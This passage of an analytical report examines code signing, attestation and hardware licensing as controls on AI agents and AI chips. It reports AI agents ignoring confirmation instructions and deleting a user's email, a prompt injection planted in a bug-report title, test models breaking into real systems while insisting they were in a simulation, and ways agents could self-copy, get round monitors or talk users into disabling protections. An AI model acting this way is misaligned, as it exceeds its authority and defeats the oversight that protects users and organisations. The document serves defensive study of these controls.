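| Runs a program it has downloaded | The kernel checks the file's signature before the program starts | Blocked, unless an approved publisher signed it |
| Writes a script and runs it | The kernel checks only the interpreter; some interpreters also check the script | PowerShell can refuse or restrict it; Python normally runs it |
| Emails the customer records with an installed program | The kernel checks the email program; the agent's permission settings may check the command | Sent, unless the settings or the user block it |
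| Copies itself to another machine | Network controls may see the transfer; the other machine checks the runner and scaffold when they start | Depends on the other machine |

The signature check fully covers only the first action. For the second, PowerShell's AllSigned setting requires every script to be signed by a trusted publisher. If the signature is valid but the publisher is unfamiliar, PowerShell asks for confirmation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that an automatic installation gets stuck at this prompt because it can't answer. An agent working in a command window may be able to answer it.

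For the third action, the only useful checks examine what the agent is doing with the program. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists several in current coding agents, and these examine commands rather than signatures. For example, GitHub Copilot lets an organisation attach its own rules that approve or reject each use of a tool, and Claude Code can restrict the agent to certain folders.

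The fourth action begins as an ordinary file transfer. Sending the 20-gigabyte model at 100 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes, which gives a network monitor some chance of detecting the transfer. If the destination is also signed-only, the copy can start only if the runner is approved there; the weights need no approval because they are data. An ordinary PC would run the copy without any checks.

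Many agents use a model that runs in its developer's data centre rather than on the laptop. To copy itself, such an agent only has to copy its instructions and the password or key for its account. Signing rules on the laptop can't stop this, but the model's developer can by cancelling the account.

### Instructions that nobody signed

An agent often doesn't need a new program, because the signed model runner already follows unsigned instructions, much as an interpreter runs a script. A script's text is fixed, so somebody could hash and approve it in advance, but an agent's instructions include every email, web page and document it reads.

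In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw when it began deleting her emails in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), had to run to the computer. No attacker was involved, and a signature check would not have prevented the deletions, because the agent was using access she had given it.

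Krebs on Security also described an attack that January on Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, and an attacker submitted one whose title contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. An allowlist that named individual programs could have blocked OpenClaw, but one that trusted everything in Cline's official updates might not have.

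### What signing can protect

Signing is more useful for protecting the software around an agent. Suppose a scaffold asks the user before deleting anything, and an agent with access to the scaffold's files removes the question. The altered scaffold no longer matches its signature, so a signed-only computer won't start it. The same check can protect the programs that log the agent's actions or limit its network access. It protects their settings only if the signature or an approved hash covers those too, and many agents keep their settings in plain text files.

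A signed-only policy also leaves fewer machines where an agent can run copies of itself and hide, for example if only 5% of those it can reach accept its runner. But one accessible machine may be enough to keep a copy running, and an attacker who wants the agent to spread can rent a server.

Signatures can also help people vet models, plug-ins and skills. A publisher can hash every file of a model's weights and sign the list of hashes, so that users can tell if someone has altered the model. A signature doesn't show how a model behaves, however, and few models on Hugging Face were signed when researchers checked. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that signatures are also useful when agents choose software components themselves. An agent can check signatures automatically, and an attacker who publishes thousands of imitation packages still can't sign them as the real publisher.

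In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the publisher is the attacker. They wrote a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents for an agent by sending them to an approved online service. The tool works, but it also keeps earlier documents. If it receives a salary sheet and later an invoice, it can hide the salary sheet in the request that sends the invoice, even though the service is allowed to see only the invoice.

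Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits where such tools can send data, missed this attack in every trial because the destination was on its list of permitted destinations. Aun and colleagues also tested 91 variants of the attack against a similar list. The list stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination.

One defence runs each request in a disposable copy of the tool and gives that copy only the data its destination may see. Malicious code in the tool still runs but has no secret data to send. Researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs with other defences. The method requires someone to label the data correctly first, and it doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as sending a destructive command to a permitted service.

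Many of the tools that AI agents use run on someone else's server, so the agent sees only the tool's replies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that publishers sign their tools, but describes how an attacker who takes over one of these servers could add instructions to replies that otherwise look normal. Agents at dozens of organisations might follow those instructions within hours. A signature on the tool's original release wouldn't reveal the attack.

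### Proof-of-Guardrail

Attestation is another way to protect an agent's controls, because it can show outsiders that the controls are running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes someone who uses an agent online and wants to know whether its developer really runs the advertised safety filter. The developer wants to prove this without revealing how the agent works.

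In this design, an open-source program containing the filter starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware records the program's hash. The private agent loads afterwards, so the hash doesn't cover it, but all its messages have to go through the open-source program. For each reply, the hardware signs a report containing the program's hash and a hash of the user's message together with the reply. The user can then check that the expected filter was running and that nobody has changed the reply since.

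Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw in Amazon's cloud. The check detected all 10 attempts to alter the filter's code, all 100 alterations to the report and all 100 to the reply. Filtering messages and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer than without the trusted execution environment (TEE), and each report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost about $138 a month instead of $7.50, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a business. Most of the increase was due to the TEE needing much more memory.

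The filter was much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, one of the two filters tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A user could therefore receive a valid proof that a filter had checked a reply, even though the filter had missed the problem. A dishonest developer could also keep testing the agent against the open-source filter until the agent's harmful replies got through.

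The measured program could also have flaws. If it let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent might bypass the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggested accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code. They warned against advertising the method as proof of safety. It would help most against developers who falsely claim to use a filter, and much less against a capable agent trying to evade one.

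### AEGIS

AEGIS is a system that checks an agent's behaviour instead of its code. Li, Niu and colleagues designed it for supercomputers, where many researchers share storage and processors (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). They were concerned that an authorised agent might follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. Checks on identity or code would find nothing wrong, because all the agent's software is genuine and it has its user's passwords and permissions.

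In AEGIS, each job has a signed profile listing the files, tools and network addresses its agent may use, with limits on how much data it can send. A monitor in the Linux kernel records what the agent opens, runs and connects to. Every second, the monitor signs a summary and sends it to a central program, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to files, pause it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

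The central program also compares agents with one another. One hijacked agent could put confidential data in a shared folder for another to send out, and each might look harmless on its own.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four staged attacks, which began respectively with poisoned data files, a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool and a pair of cooperating agents. It caught each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. Checking every ten seconds instead of every second raised the delay to five seconds. The central checks used less than 0.06% of processor time, but the monitor slowed file operations by up to 28% in tests that only performed file operations.

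In a replay of the four attacks against other defences, a strict sandbox, file auditing and a system for detecting data leaks each caught two. AEGIS needed several kinds of rule to catch all four. A version of AEGIS that checked only which files and folders an agent used caught none.

These results come from a small test of attacks that the designers chose. AEGIS raised no false alarms on any of the 42 harmless actions, but if those actions were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a supercomputer whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would have around 700 false alarms a day.

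Li and colleagues acknowledged that AEGIS can't detect a harmful action that the profile allows. It also acts only after a violation, and the attacks typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That is tiny for a research dataset but enough for a password or a 256-bit encryption key, which is 32 bytes. AEGIS also depends on an uncompromised kernel, which a signed-only policy and Secure Boot could help provide.

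### Agents that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python registry. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic judged its reasoning biased and its behaviour reckless, but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what it had done.

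Allowing only signed software on the machines where the models were working would have been impractical, because the tests required attack tools. Anthropic thought that isolating those machines from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. On the 15 systems, an ordinary signature check would probably have approved Python but not checked the package, because Python treats it as scripts. A list of accepted package publishers would have been more useful, because the model had registered a new account to upload the package.

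Anthropic also tested whether newer monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors caught them reliably, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Such claims can't affect a signature check, which is an advantage for the few actions the check covers.

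Isolation isn't always possible, because some agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In September, the institute also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

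### When agents can break approved software

AI agents are quickly getting better at attacking networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's December test on a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

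Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their defences (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

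Agents can find unknown flaws in approved programs, which is the most important consideration for a signed-only policy. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without help. GPT-6 Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical". A model can reach that level by developing working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human intervention.

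Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 63% of the easy tasks involving real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol completed between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories.

In the earlier example of a machine with 20 approved programs, increasing each program's yearly chance of being exploited from 1% to 5% would raise the chance of at least one successful attack from 18% to 64%. Strict signing would still force an intruder to break in again after a restart, but this is less of a deterrent if an agent can repeat the attack automatically for a few dollars.

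Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so the risk need not keep rising. Blocking the easy routes still helps against many attackers. Krebs on Security described an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker moved on to easier targets when they met stronger defences.

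### When the agent can approve the exception

An agent that can change the policy doesn't need to find a flaw. On a Windows PC, an agent with administrator rights could switch off the 2026 driver rule with the same command and restart that an administrator would use. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard could also click through warnings meant for a person, and enter the password if its user had shared it.

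Requirements for physical presence hold up better. An agent can't hold down a Mac's power button, or press keys at the screen that Linux PCs display before the operating system loads, unless someone has connected a device that relays the keyboard over a network. But it can ask its user to do these things. Someone who has relied on an agent for months may follow its instructions more readily than a stranger's on the phone, especially if it says the change is needed to finish their work.

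Agents that write software could also misuse a signing key. Keeping the key on a USB token stops an agent from copying it, but the token will sign any file the computer sends. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes that a person or a separate trusted program register the hash of the permitted file before the agent starts, using a command the agent can't access. If someone tricks the agent into submitting a different file, the hashes don't match and the system won't sign it. This works only if the file's exact contents are known beforehand, which rules out any program the agent has yet to write.

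A coding agent may create and test dozens of new programs in an hour. If a person has to approve each one, the agent loses much of its value, and if the agent can approve them itself, the policy no longer restricts it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem by running the agent inside a small virtual machine. Every connection, credential or file that crosses the boundary needs a signed decision from an outside program that the agent can't alter. The agent can then safely run any program inside, as long as the boundary software has no flaw it can exploit.

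## Could AI chips be made to run only approved work?

An AI agent can copy its files to almost any computer, but the largest AI models run well only on specialised chips that few people own. Some proposals would therefore restrict those chips and leave ordinary computers alone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) explains why restricting AI chips to approved work might be practical. The chips are expensive and specialised, a leading developer needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Most are in large data centres, which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the chips to uranium, which governments controlled to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

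Doctorow's objection, that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except those somebody dislikes, also applies to AI chips. They do much the same arithmetic to train a chatbot as to forecast the weather. But many of the proposals limit the size of a job rather than its purpose, and a chip can count operations without identifying what they are for.

### One licence, from request to expiry

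No AI chip on the market needs a government's signature for each large job. Suppose a future rule lets chips run small jobs freely but requires a licence for any training run of more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. A company wants to use 1,000 chips for a run of 5 × 10^23. One cycle could work like this:

1. The licensing body sends the company a nonce. A security processor beside each chip signs it, together with the chip's identity number and firmware version, and the company returns the 1,000 reports with its application.
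2. The licensing body checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that none of the chips is listed as stolen, and decides whether to approve the run.
3. It signs a licence that names the 1,000 chips, allows each of them 5 × 10^20 operations, and is valid from 1 to 30 March.
4. The company loads the licence. Each security processor checks the signature, looks for its own chip's number, compares the dates with its clock and unlocks the chip for large jobs.
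5. The security processors count operations as the chips work. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, each chip uses up its allowance in about two weeks and stops.
6. If the company needs more, it sends in the signed counts and applies for a new licence. Otherwise, the licence expires on 30 March and the chips go back to running only small jobs.

The licence names the chips it covers, so the company can't use it on others. The company could try to set the clock back, so the clock has to be as well protected as the keys. It could also divide the run into many small jobs that need no licence. To prevent this, the security processors would have to exchange signed counts and add them up, or limit how many unlicensed chips can work together.

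### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe hardware that could enforce such licences. Their design, called flexHEG, has three main parts:

- **A guarantee processor** sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, sign reports about them and block work that breaks a rule.
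- **A tamper-proof enclosure** surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If it detects an attempt to open it, it wipes the signing keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip for good.
- **Updatable rules** are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. The processor could require an update every three months, for example, and stop the chip if none arrives.

Putting the memory inside the enclosure would make it much harder to attach the cheap circuit boards that researchers have used to attack server memory. An attacker might try cutting the power before opening the enclosure. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested a circuit that uses electricity to keep a charge of nanothermite from igniting. Cutting the power would ignite the charge, which burns hot enough to destroy the chip.

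Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. An owner might use the guarantee processor only to prove something to a customer, without imposing any restrictions.

One possible rule would keep a model's weights encrypted except on named devices. An agent that copied its weights to a rented server would then be unable to use them there. This would restrict the use of unsigned weights, which a signed-only policy on an ordinary computer does not check, but an agent could still do harm from the approved device.

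Much of the hardware was at an early stage when the memo appeared. Petrie and colleagues rated the components from 2 to 6 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, and hoped for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. They were confident that some version would work, but warned that early ones might have to compromise on security.

### Checking where a chip is

American legislators are considering the much more modest step of finding out where exported chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow smugglers through many countries and companies.

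TechSpot describes how a chip could report its location by exchanging messages with a server that measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a one-time number and receives the signed reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to extract its key and answer from a computer in Singapore.

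Delays and indirect routes in real networks make the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city.

### The Chip Security Act

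Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted to go further. Reuters reported that his plan would have required regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The startup rules would have applied a signed-only policy to whole chips.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Foster co-sponsored in the House, focuses on tracking chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left stronger measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, for a later study. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company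 statements and signals from the chip itself as ways to comply with the bill.

The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other measures would be attached with it, one banning sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

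### NVIDIA's position

In August 2025 NVIDIA said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The company argued that hackers could use such features too, and that no secret backdoor is good.

NVIDIA's trade association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the opposite. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, pointed out that prototype location checks already ran on NVIDIA's H100 chips. It also complained that the industry wanted proof that the technology worked worldwide before anyone deployed it, which is impossible.

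NVIDIA changed its policy on 30 November, the day before its chief executive faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove which chips they have and where. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions NVIDIA has sold. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. According to another Newsroom America report, the company had earlier declined to say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

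A smuggler can leave the tool switched off. But a chip that stops reporting gives an inspector a reason to visit, which helps an agency that can't visit every site.

NVIDIA's objection to kill switches doesn't apply to location checks, because a chip can report where it is without anyone being able to turn it off. The objection is stronger against licences. FlexHEG would partly address it, because the design would be open source and nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely. But a chip would be designed to stop if it missed one of its three-monthly updates, unlike PCs, which kept starting after their Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026. Whoever issues the updates could therefore stop every chip by withholding them, and so could an attacker who kept the issuer offline for long enough.

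### Verifying a pause

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead an agreement that halts progress towards superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored site.

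If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore works well against very large runs but poorly against medium-sized ones. The ban itself is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum.

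Attestation could let each country check the other's training runs without learning their exact size or anything about the models' design. Every guarantee processor involved in a run would sign its count, and one of them would add up the counts and publish only a signed statement that the total was below 10^24.

Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, then add tamper-resistant mechanisms later to allow more kinds of harmless work with fewer inspections. That order is sensible while nobody has shown that such hardware can withstand attack by a government. Attestation also reveals nothing about a data centre the other side doesn't know about, so the draft depends on intelligence agencies, purchase records, electricity use and whistleblowers to find hidden chips.

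Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. The draft therefore restricts some research too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could test a model during training and stop the training if the model became too capable, but they acknowledge that developers might train it to do badly on the tests.

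### Governments that hold the hardware

A government that wants to cheat can have its best laboratories attack chips it owns, but breaking one chip would not be enough. If a laboratory could open one enclosure a day without triggering its tamper response, it would need 27 years to unlock 10,000 chips, but a hundred such laboratories could do it in 100 days. The enclosure therefore has to make each attack slow and expensive as well as difficult.

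A flaw that works on every chip, such as a bug in the guarantee processor's firmware or a stolen key that can certify other keys, would be far worse. Researchers extracted a key of this kind from an Intel server in 2025. A government could also tamper with chips during manufacture. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes keeping the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. Rival countries could each build one part and inspect the other's, though finding a hidden change in a modern chip is very hard.

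### Who signs

If one government held the only key, it could cut off a foreign rival's hospitals and laboratories along with its military, or refuse licences to companies that had criticised it. China would be very unlikely to accept a key held only by the United States. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China has objected even to the much milder bills in Congress.

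The 2024 memo proposes that several parties sign each firmware update, and licences could work the same way. Suppose that each signer has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt or coerced, and a separate 5% chance of refusing a reasonable renewal or being unable to sign it:

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt signers can approve something harmful | Chance that a reasonable renewal fails |
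|---|---|---|
| 1, from a single signer | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 3 million |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 of 5 | 1 in 3 million | 23% |

Requiring three of five signers is much safer on both counts than relying on one. But governments do not act independently, as this scheme assumes. If three of the five are allies, they may act together. If the United States and China each insist on a veto, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing to renew.

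A better arrangement might require four signatures to change the rules but only two to renew an existing licence. Two corrupt signers could then keep renewing a licence that the others wanted to end. The chance of this is 2.3% on the same figures. Petrie and colleagues also mention "irrevocably allowed workloads", jobs that no later rule could forbid. Guaranteeing that a hospital could keep running its existing programs would make the system less useful for blackmail.

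### Chips already sold

The chips that companies already own have none of this hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding location checks through a firmware upgrade, but someone with smuggled chips has no reason to install it. Adding an enclosure to existing chips would be even harder.

New chips would gradually outnumber the old ones. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the mechanism, unrestricted chips would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. But the old chips could still do everything they can do now. They would matter less only if dangerous models kept needing more computing power, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

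### The cost to open computing

Restricting AI chips would limit ordinary owners much less than allowing only signed software on every PC. They could still write a program, change their operating system or install an app from a stranger without asking permission. Most of those who needed licences would be companies with lawyers and compliance staff, and under flexHEG these companies could inspect the design of the device that restricted them.

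Universities and small AI companies would lose more, because waiting several weeks for approval could make them lose a project. Some rules would most clearly harm open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a model's weights must stay encrypted except on approved chips, people can't run it on their own computers or change it, even if its developer would like them to. The draft agreement's restrictions on research could also stop people from publishing training methods, whatever hardware they used.

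If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the $500,000 worth of chips that the draft lets people keep unmonitored would cost about $31,000 after ten years. A limit meant for data centres would then begin to cover small businesses and serious hobbyists. Raising the limit would avoid this, but a government worried about more efficient algorithms would want to lower it.
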